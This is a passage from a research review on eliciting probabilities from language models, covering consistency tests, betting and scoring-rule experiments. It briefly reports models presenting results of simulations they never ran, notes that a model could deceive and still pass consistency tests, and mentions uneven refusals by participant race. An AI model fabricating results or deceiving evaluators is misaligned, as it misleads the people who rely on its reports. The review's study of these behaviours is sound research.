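When the models answered the questions in separate chats, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode.

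These rates measure how often a guaranteed profit existed, but not how large it was. If a model gives 40% for one description of an event and 41% for another, it has broken the third rule. The rates can therefore look alarming even when the inconsistencies are small. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is more informative about their size.

### Arithmetic or belief

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts across conversations. When earlier answers are in its context, a model can make later ones consistent with them, which would count as contamination in an experiment with people.

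A model can produce consistent answers in one context window by arithmetic alone. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the probabilities of three bins determine the fourth and therefore all 14 answers. The model could choose three arbitrary probabilities that sum to at most 1, calculate the rest, and still give consistent answers.

Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. Answers became more consistent when the same prompt asked about an event and its opposite, as one would expect if the model subtracted one answer from 100%. They became less consistent when the prompt paired events whose probabilities don't determine each other, so adding questions to the prompt didn't by itself improve consistency.

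Filbry and colleagues' other experiments show how much a model can do by calculation. They invented classes of proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities and asked them to update on test results. Some models in reasoning mode calculated nearly exact answers. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, models set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. A model can therefore make up a distribution and present it as the result of careful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answers once it could run code.

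A model that calculates one probability from another may still believe the result, since people also work out some probabilities this way. A researcher can test whether the model is only subtracting its first answer from 100% by changing the order of the questions. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing when asked in separate context windows. The researcher then asks both questions in one window, with the win first in half of the runs and the loss first in the other half. If the model answers 60% and 40% when the win comes first, but 50% for each when the loss comes first, its second answer is just 100% minus the first. If it gives a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing in both orders, its estimate doesn't depend on the order.

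## Whether stated probabilities predict choices

Someone who reports an 80% chance of Red should prefer a bet on Red to an equal bet on Blue. Economists therefore often judge reported probabilities by how well they predict choices. Several groups have run this check on language models, and their results seem to conflict.

### How often players follow their own reports

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had pairs of students play a game 60 times. Both players chose Green or Red, and they always shared eight points. The first player received:

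| First player's choice | Opponent plays Green | Opponent plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6 | 3 |
| Red | 3 | 5 |

Before each round, the players reported how likely the opponent was to play each color and earned up to ten cents under the quadratic rule. If the opponent plays Green with probability q, the first player expects 3 + 3q points from Green and 5 − 2q from Red. Green is therefore the *best response* (the choice with the highest expected payoff given the belief) whenever q is above 40%.

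Players chose the best response to their own reported beliefs almost 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The best response to beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves matched only about 55% of their choices. The reported beliefs therefore revealed something about the players' thinking that the history of the game did not, even though they predicted the opponent's moves no better than the calculated beliefs did.

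In some more complicated games, players less often choose the action that is best given their stated probabilities. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) used 14 games with three choices per player. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) collected data on how often players did this in several experiments, including one by Pedro Rey-Biel (2009), and added a new experiment with four choices.

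| Experiment | Choices per player | Best responses to own report | Rate from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% |
| The same, with beliefs asked first | 3 | 59% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel, games with a fixed total payoff | 3 | 69% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% |

### Why people depart from their reports

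Some departures are probably careless mistakes. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a player who thinks the opponent has a 50% chance of playing Green expects 4.5 points from playing Green and 4 from Red. A point was worth five cents, so choosing Red costs 2.5 cents on average. But mistakes don't seem to explain all the departures. An earlier version of the three-choice study, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004), used a statistical model that allowed for noise and still rejected consistency between choices and reported beliefs.

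Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think people see the game differently in the two tasks. According to another early version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing. For example, a player might pick the option with the highest average payoff and study the opponent's payoffs only when asked to predict their move.

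Players may also have no belief until someone asks for one. This would help explain why best responses were more common when players were asked before they chose. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) also found that, in a matching-pennies experiment, learning models fitted play better when players had to state beliefs, but only for the players whose behavior the question changed. Nyarko and Schotter, however, compared games with and without the question and found no sign that asking made players rely more on their stated beliefs.

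Wolff and Folli propose that people are uncertain about the probability itself. A football fan might accept a bet thinking the team has a 60% chance of winning, then estimate the chance at 33% on the way home without learning anything new. In their model, a person draws a number from a range of possible beliefs each time they need one and acts as if it were exact.

Suppose 85% of a player's possible beliefs about Green lie above the 40% threshold. If the player independently draws one belief for the report and one for the choice, the probability that both fall on the same side of the threshold is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. That is close to Nyarko and Schotter's figure, even though this player never lies or miscalculates.

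To test the model, Wolff and Folli asked some participants for the same belief again after seven seconds. Participants often gave a different answer, and the model predicted when they would. People with more uncertain beliefs also more often made choices that didn't fit the beliefs they had reported, even after Wolff and Folli accounted for the cost of mistakes.

These best-response rates assume that players want to earn as many points as possible. A player who cares about the other player's earnings could look inconsistent even when acting on honestly reported beliefs.

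### Two tests that work for any goals

A language model's goals, if it has any, are unknown, so Yamin and colleagues developed two tests that don't depend on them. The tests collect a model's stated probability and its decision in separate context windows, then compare both with the true outcome.

The *sufficiency* test checks whether a model's decisions carry information about the outcome that its reported probabilities leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill and 15% of the others are, the decisions separate the sick from the healthy better than the reports do, so the model must have used information that its reports didn't convey.

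The test doesn't depend on the model's goals or on the accuracy of its reports. A model that puts more weight on avoiding missed illnesses may diagnose more of the patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill, but if that is all it believes about each one, it has no basis for picking out the sick ones. If 60% of both the diagnosed and the undiagnosed patients were ill, the reports would be badly calibrated but would still pass.

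The *monotonicity* test checks whether choices shift in one direction as the report rises. With two options, the share of positive diagnoses must not fall. Yamin and colleagues also let the models defer, so they needed a more general condition. Let d_a be the value of action a when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy, and let q_a(p) be how often the model takes that action when it reports p. The sum

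Σ q_a(p) × d_a

must not fall as p rises.

The researchers don't know the values of d_a, so they look for any values that satisfy the condition. For example, they could try 0 for "healthy", 0.4 for deferring and 1 for "ill". Suppose that at low reports the model answers "healthy" for 70% of patients, defers for 20% and answers "ill" for 10%. The sum of these shares, weighted by the values, is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.18. If the shares at higher reports are 30%, 40% and 30%, the sum rises to 0.46. If, for every possible set of values, the sum falls at some point as the reports rise, the choices are inconsistent with the reports whatever the model's goals are.

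Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are the only ones that can be tested from reports, decisions and outcomes alone. If both hold, the data could have come from an agent that held the reported beliefs and acted on them nearly rationally.

Passing both tests still doesn't show that the reports are truthful. A model that halved every probability, reporting 40% when it believed 80%, would pass because its reports would keep the same information and order. A model that pulled its reports toward the middle could pass for the same reason. A price list can detect such distortions because it compares the event with known chances. Yamin and colleagues also note that a sophisticated model could deceive deliberately and pass.

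### Results from four clinical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated cases of fever and crying in children, based on probability models built by a pediatric expert. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each.

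All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how far they failed, the researchers predicted the outcome from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
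| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Only eight of the 16 improvements are clearly above zero, including all four for heart disease. A negative number means adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse. For most combinations other than heart disease and Llama, the report contained nearly all the useful information in the decision. Correcting the reports for poor calibration did not make them pass the test.

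The models did better on monotonicity. The researchers sorted the reports into five groups from lowest to highest. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in the expected direction from each group to the next. In six, the data were consistent with no shift at some steps. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition, and its sum fell by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without misreporting its belief. For example, it may report both 28% and 32% as 30%, while its decisions still reflect the difference. It can also fail if it arrives at a different probability in each context window. The decision then reflects a second noisy estimate, and two estimates usually predict the outcome better than one. This last explanation applies Wolff and Folli's account of people to models.

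Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reports were consistent with one another. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of being a smoker, and the risk of disease is 30% for smokers and 10% for nonsmokers. The patient's overall risk should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. The language models usually had much larger errors on this test than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Language models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model's reports can guide its choices even when they break the rules of probability.

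### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

If a single report is a noisy measure of belief, combining several answers should give a better measure. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

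One question asked for a numerical probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range of probabilities. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 presented four decision problems in three wordings each:

| Act if the probability is at least | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Bet |
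|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 points or lose 1 |

A bet that wins w points with probability p and otherwise loses one point has an expected value of pw − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(w + 1). A risk-neutral agent should therefore make the same choice for all three wordings in a row.

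Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number per case, z, which they interpret as the model's belief. For each decision, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t),

where t is the threshold the model actually uses and β measures how sharply it switches there. If t is 20% and z is 30%, a model with β = 4 acts 90% of the time, and one with β = 1 acts 63% of the time.

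To test this on new cases, they estimated z from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which a model gave different answers. Random predictions would score 50%, and those for the most capable models scored roughly 80% to 95%. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions, though it should have improved them if these models used one estimate for stating probabilities and another for making decisions.

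For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other available answers combined, measured above chance. For example, if the full set ordered 92% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 89%, subtracting the 50% expected by chance from each would give a share of 39/42, or 93%. The share was lower for weaker models, whose stated probabilities were also less closely related to their choices.

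Weaker models also treated equivalent wordings differently, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision under another wording. If such a model accepts a bet only above 35% when 20% should be enough, a researcher who infers its belief from refused bets will underestimate it. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this caution. The strongest models showed little difference between wordings and came closest to using the thresholds in their instructions.

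Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a belief depends on the reasoning that precedes it. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. A model's answers also generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same passage.

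This supports the idea that some of the failures in the clinical tasks came from comparing two separate estimates. Smolin and Wilder also found that, given z, the decisions of capable models added little information about the true outcome. However, they estimated z partly from those decisions, which makes their test easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' version.

### Bets against the stated belief

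In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

After measuring a model's belief, the researchers showed it a market probability in a separate prompt and asked it to bet some of its $100. A model whose belief p is above the market probability m should bet on Yes. To maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money. For a belief of 55.4% and a market probability of 45.4%, that is about $18.30.

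Each model bet on the side its belief favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in most cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal amounts than bets of zero would have been. The bets weren't random, though, since models mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal to maximizing expected money.

Pal and colleagues' results differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two studies tested different models. Pal and colleagues' models were all older than GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest in Smolin and Wilder's later study. The weaker models in that study also had trouble with bets.

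The betting test is also stricter, because it depends on the size of the reported probabilities as well as their order. A model that always reported half the probability it believed could still have predictable choices in Smolin and Wilder's analysis, which estimates each decision threshold from the data. In the betting test, the same model would appear inconsistent whenever the market probability fell between its report and its belief.

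Pal and colleagues also gave the model different information when it bet. The betting prompt showed the market probability, which the belief prompt had not, and asked for a new estimate. A model that first reported 70% might see a market probability of 45% and revise its estimate to 47%. It should still bet on Yes, but if its estimates varied around 47% with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would bet on No about 34% of the time. Showing the market probability in both prompts would make the comparison fairer.

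The wording may also have encouraged models to choose Yes, because the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print illustrates the formula only with a bet on Yes. Most models bet correctly in a simpler test with a fair coin, but that prompt had examples for both sides.

Another problem is that one of Pal and colleagues' two measures of belief was the probability of the token "T" when the model had to answer true or false. As in the urn example, that probability can be near 100% even if the model's degree of belief in the event is only 60%. If the market probability is 70%, the model should then bet on No, but by this measure Yes would be the consistent bet. This problem can't explain the mismatches between bets and stated probabilities, which were also common.

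The models were more consistent when a user told them their answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means the model kept its answers more often at each higher level of confidence. When they measured confidence by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.04. Llama's score rose to 0.59 when they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed.

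Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. The measures may miss the belief that guides a model's actions, or the model may not have a fixed belief to measure. They suspect both are partly true, and recommend judging elicitation methods by both their calibration and how well they predict actions.

### Reports and choices in one conversation

Models look more consistent when they state a probability and make the decision together. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for failure. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

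The models' decisions closely followed a threshold in their stated probabilities. The models were risk averse and generally required better than even odds, but they were also overconfident. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, yet every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after it saw itself fail. Barkan and colleagues therefore attribute the poor decisions to the estimates, whereas Pal and colleagues found that models didn't act on their estimates.

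This experiment makes it easier for a model's decisions to agree with its stated probabilities. The model can read its own estimate when it decides, and the researchers chose the threshold that best fitted the decisions. If a model accepted 90% of contracts, a threshold of zero would correctly predict 90% of its decisions even if its estimates were meaningless.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement without asking for a number. Five frontier models chose which chemical and biological experiments to run next. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the first five thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the chosen experiments. The second model often gave substantial probability to options that weren't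 selected, so it wasn't simply copying the choices. But the reasoning it read led directly to the choice, so the result doesn't show that beliefs would agree across separate context windows.

A model can state informative probabilities and still make bad decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often kept answering when mistakes carried a high penalty, although they could have used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A model that answers whenever it is more than 40% sure would pass the monotonicity test but could lose many points.

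Stated confidence can also predict a choice without being a good estimate of accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models without reasoning mode answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct. For these models, "80%" may be a better measure of how ready they are to commit to an answer than of how likely the answer is to be right.

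## Plain questions compared with incentivized ones

Using payments to elicit beliefs takes money, time and explanation, so economists have compared it with simply asking. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, compared six methods of eliciting beliefs about the other player's behavior in a simple two-player game. One method, *introspection*, was a plain question with no reward for accuracy. The other five, which included scoring rules and matching probabilities, used rewards.

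Beliefs from the paid methods predicted the players' own choices better than beliefs from the plain question did. But the plain question did just as well on additivity and on accuracy (how well beliefs predicted other players' choices). An earlier version of the study found no differences among the five paid methods.

This is roughly what we would expect. A proper reward should tie reports more closely to beliefs, and so to choices, but it can't correct a mistaken belief.

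### A flat fee against two mechanisms

In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) recruited 470 people through an online marketplace for small jobs and had each answer five sets of questions. One group earned a flat 20 cents per set. The other two groups could win 40 cents per set, one under the lottery mechanism and the other under the binarized rule, based on one randomly chosen answer from each set. All three groups read that they had nothing to gain by misstating their beliefs. Burdea and Woon explained the rules but kept numbers to a minimum, because Danz and colleagues had found that detailed information about the incentives led to more false reports.

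The questions in the first set were about dice rolls and similar events with known probabilities. The table shows how well the groups answered them and what the methods required of the groups.

| Measure | Flat fee | Lottery mechanism | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct probabilities | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Questions about the payment answered correctly at first try | 72% | 47% | 73% |
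| Difficulty of the instructions, from 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| Time for the whole study, in minutes | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.1 |

The differences in accuracy and error were not statistically significant. The paid methods took about three minutes longer, mostly because participants had to read the rules and answer questions about them. Those questions differed between groups, so the low score for the lottery mechanism may partly reflect harder questions.

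Skill with probabilities mattered much more than payment. Among attentive college graduates who earned the flat fee, those who did well on a short probability test answered correctly about 87% of the time, while the rate for those who did poorly was 43 percentage points lower.

A later study, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), was less favorable to the paid methods. Participants made larger errors under the binarized rule than with a plain question, and the lottery mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research center that published the study, people with better probability skills made smaller errors under the lottery mechanism but not under the binarized rule. Participants who found the lottery mechanism difficult often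 tried harder, which made them more accurate.

### When payment helps

Other results support paying people for accuracy. Gächter and Renner found that people predicted others' contributions to a common fund more accurately when accuracy earned them money. Burdea and Woon's own participants also gave more informative answers to some questions when they were paid for accuracy.

Those questions were about political and historical facts, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy. Answers of exactly 50% were 8.5 percentage points less common under the binarized rule than under the flat fee. Answers on the correct side of 50% were 8.8 points more common, so participants didn't just pick a side at random to avoid the middle. When the question was whether another participant had judged a fact correctly, the binarized rule reduced answers of 50% by 13.8 points and the lottery mechanism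 reduced them by 8.3.

The stakes were too small to explain this change. Suppose a participant thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true but reports 50%. Under the binarized rule, this lowers the chance of winning 40 cents by 9 percentage points. Only one of the four answers in the set counts, so the average loss is 0.9 cents, or half that under the lottery mechanism. Burdea and Woon suggest that the incentives made participants think harder about questions they might otherwise have answered with 50%.

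The extra effort that payment encourages does not always improve answers. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* tested this with factual questions in representative online surveys. Paying for accuracy improved beliefs about public school spending but not about average earnings in different professions. Clusters of identical answers about school spending suggested that people had looked the figure up, and encouraging them to use a search engine had a very similar effect. The payment therefore produced more accurate figures for school spending but made the survey a worse measure of what people had believed beforehand.

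A person who misunderstands a mechanism may respond to incentives that don't exist. But Burdea and Woon found weak evidence that people without a college degree were more accurate under the paid methods. For each mechanism, the result was statistically significant on only one of their two measures of accuracy.

A reward should be most useful when people have a reason to misreport, such as wanting to look skilled. Nobody has such a reason when the question is about a die. But a paid method can also distort reports. If people enjoy betting on their own success, they will prefer that bet to a lottery with the same chance of winning, so their matching probability will be too high. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, estimate that this preference led subjects under a paid method to overstate their beliefs about themselves by 18%.

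Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha ranked elicitation methods by complexity in a 2021 review. They called the lottery mechanism "more complex" and the binarized rule "very complex", according to Burdea and Woon. But Burdea and Woon's own participants found the lottery mechanism harder, perhaps because the instructions for the binarized rule avoided formulas. The complexity of these methods is a reason to start with a plain question, and to add a mechanism only if subjects can understand its rules and either have a reason to misreport or need an incentive to think.

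### Announcing a score to a model

Yamin and colleagues tested a model's response to incentives by adding a few sentences to their clinical questions. The plain version described a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. The incentivized version first told the model that its estimates would be evaluated by their squared difference from the true outcome, then explained the rule and asked for its best estimate.

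Random variation alone would produce some difference between the two versions. Two independent answers with a standard deviation of s typically differ by about 1.4 × s. The table compares this benchmark with the typical difference between the two versions, averaged over four medical tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Standard deviation with the plain prompt | Difference expected from chance | Difference between the prompts |
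|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 13.6 | 21.8 |

The announcement had no visible effect on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, but Llama's reports changed by more than chance would explain. On the diabetes task, its reports differed by 25.2 points between the prompts, compared with a standard deviation of 4.0 points in its answers to the plain prompt.

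These figures measure how far Llama's reports moved, but not in which direction or whether they became more accurate. They also don't show that Llama was trying to get a better score. The announcement opened with the word "IMPORTANT" and contained a request for a "best" estimate, and either could have changed the answers.

### Betting with an invented currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) used bets instead of a score. In this preregistered pilot, three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models had answered each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. The predictors worked in four rounds of 25 questions and learned after each round which answers had been correct.

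In the control runs, the predictors answered yes or no, with accuracy as the goal. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction at even odds. They started with 1,000,000 coins and were told to finish with as many as possible. There were nine runs of each kind, three per predictor.

Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 12.0 points in the betting runs and 2.9 points in the control runs. This difference was significant (p = 0.011), but the betting runs finished only 4.9 points above the control runs, and nearly half of the difference arose because they had started 4.1 points below.

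The predictors may also have improved mainly by learning which models were weak, with little insight into individual questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A predictor that always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, close to the 87.2% that the betting runs reached in the last round.

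The size of the bets was more informative:

| Stake, in coins | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were more often correct, which suggests that the predictors could tell easy predictions from difficult ones. But the table combines all four rounds, and the predictors had more money to bet in the later rounds, when they were also more accurate. With 150 predictions per round, they could bet at most 6,667 coins per prediction on average in the first round. By the last round, their balances averaged 4.3 million coins, enough to bet about 28,700 per prediction. Comparing bets within each round would show how much of the pattern remains.

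A stake is also harder to interpret than a probability. In the first round, a risk-neutral predictor would bet the maximum on the ten or so predictions it considered most likely and almost nothing on the rest. Its bets would then show which predictions it was most confident in, but not how confident it was. A predictor that maximized the expected logarithm of its wealth would spread its money more evenly. Todasco's control runs collected only yes-or-no answers, so the pilot can't show whether bets reveal more than asking for a percentage would.

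Besides introducing money, the betting runs required the models to write down a stake for each prediction and added gains and losses to the feedback, which in the control runs covered only correct answers. Writing down a stake may have made the models consider their uncertainty, whether or not they valued the coins.

### Scores with the truth hidden or shown

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, at least partly separated the score from the feedback. Their October 2026 experiment also used two urns. The model knew what each urn contained and saw a chip drawn from the selected one. A simulated participant then drew a chip from the same urn and announced its color, telling the truth 80% of the time. The model didn't know this rate and had to state how reliable the participant was. An answer of 50% meant ignoring the announcement.

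The main subject of the study was whether the participant's description affected the answer. Without a score, GPT-5.6 Luna on high reasoning gave a reliability of exactly 50% in 55% of sessions when the participant was a Black elementary-school pupil, and in 20% when the pupil was white. Arnold and colleagues then compared three arrangements over repeated rounds:

- The model received no score.
- The model knew that a quadratic rule would score its stated reliability, but never learned whether the participant had told the truth.
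- The same rule applied, and the model saw the participant's chip after each round.

The table shows how often models answered exactly 50%. The ranges cover four descriptions of the participant. The figures without a score come from separate one-round sessions with 22 descriptions, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model and reasoning setting | No score | First round, scored with the truth hidden |
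|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 31% | 97–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 39% | 60–87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 23% | 73–97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 10–27% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% |

The score alone changed the reports of four of the five models, but in different directions. Luna kept its answer at 50% for all twelve rounds, which earned 0.75 points per round, while a report of 80% would have earned an average of 0.84.

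When the models also saw the truth, Luna, Terra and Sonnet again started by answering 50% in most sessions. After twelve rounds, their stated reliabilities had risen to between 74% and 80%. Opus initially rated the participant as reliable, then adjusted its reports to fit the record. Over the last rounds, the stated reliabilities of participants described as Black and as white differed by less than 2 points in four of the five models.

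Luna's reports followed *Laplace's rule of succession*. If k of the first n announcements were true, the rule puts the probability that the next one is true at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With a participant who tells the truth 80% of the time, the rule's estimate starts at 50% and reaches an average of 75% by the twelfth round. Luna's average rose from 51% to 76%. A forecaster who followed the rule exactly would earn an average of 0.809 points per round, and Luna earned 0.808.

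This close match makes hedging an unlikely explanation for the first answers. A model that moved its reports toward 50% to secure a steady score should have kept doing so as evidence accumulated. Laplace's rule is also the correct Bayesian method for someone who initially considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. The announcement may therefore have led Luna to drop the ordinary assumption that people usually tell the truth and start from complete ignorance. The prompt described 50% as "no information", which may have made that answer more likely.

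Arnold and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining scoring with revealed truth. Their comparison shows that a score without feedback wasn't enough, but they didn't run sessions that revealed the truth without a score. Luna might have learned from the participant's record just as well in such sessions.

Small changes in wording may also matter. An early draft of the prompt warned that hedging toward 50% would lose points. Arnold and colleagues removed the warning after it moved a report in one pilot session from 50% to 100%. Announcing a score also affected whether a model answered at all. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of 120 first rounds when it was told of a score. Without a score, it had refused 23% of first rounds when the participant was described as Black and 7% when the participant was described as white.

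### Four explanations and their controls

Announcing a score could change a model's answers by giving it a motive, clarifying the question, prompting more reasoning, or evoking texts about forecasting from its training data. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

| Possible effect of the announcement | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a motive | Announce a score based on absolute error | Reports move to 0 or 100% |
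| Clarifies the question | Explain what the number should mean, without a score | Reports change as they did with the score |
| Prompts more reasoning | Ask for careful reasoning, without a score | Reports change as they did with the score, but not when reasoning is off |
| Evokes texts about forecasting | Describe a forecasting contest that uses squared errors, and state that this answer will receive no score | Reports change as they did with the score |

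The absolute-error prompt is the most useful of these because it separates motive from the other three explanations. Like the earlier payment of ten cents per percentage point, an absolute-error score rewards exaggeration, so a model that wants a good score should report 0 or 100%. The prompt is otherwise almost the same as the squared-error one, so if announcing a score only clarifies the question, prompts reasoning or evokes forecasting texts, the two prompts should produce similar reports.

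Yamin and colleagues wrote an absolute-error prompt for their clinical questions and another that asks for Bayesian reasoning without mentioning a score, but their published comparison covers only the squared-error version. Running all of these prompts on Llama would help explain why its reports changed so much. The test should also include an irrelevant note of the same length, because Andrews and Sarkar found that such notes can change a model's answers.

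The reliability experiment needs a more specific control for the possibility that announcing a score clarified the question. The researcher could tell Luna to treat the participant as a typical person in one version and to consider every reliability equally likely in another, then run both versions with and without a score. If Luna's answers depended on the stated assumption but not on the score, the original announcement probably changed how Luna interpreted the question.

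## Models that can work out the best report but do not give it

A language model may be able to derive the best report under a scoring rule but still not give that report when the rule applies to its own answer. Researchers who study AI agents call this kind of failure the *knowing-doing gap*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model writing out a correct method for a problem and then failing to follow it.

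Suppose a model believes that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A researcher asks for the probability and announces a linear score,

S = 1 − |r − y|,

where r is the report and y is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. The model scores r after a win and 1 − r after a loss, so its expected score is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

This increases with r, so the best report is 100%. For a general belief p, the slope is 2p − 1, so the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. This rule is equivalent to the earlier payment of ten cents per percentage point.

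A capable model can solve this as a math exercise in a few lines. If the researcher instead announces the score and asks about a real election, the same model may still answer 70%.

### Why an improper rule is the sharper test

The table shows the expected scores for a belief of 70% under the linear score and the quadratic rule.

| Report | Linear score | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
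| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a model's belief is 70%, it reports 70% under the quadratic rule whether it maximizes its expected score or ignores the score and answers the question. The same is true of any other strictly proper rule, so none of them can distinguish the two kinds of model. The linear score can, because a model that maximizes its expected score reports 100% under it, while one that ignores the score still reports 70%.

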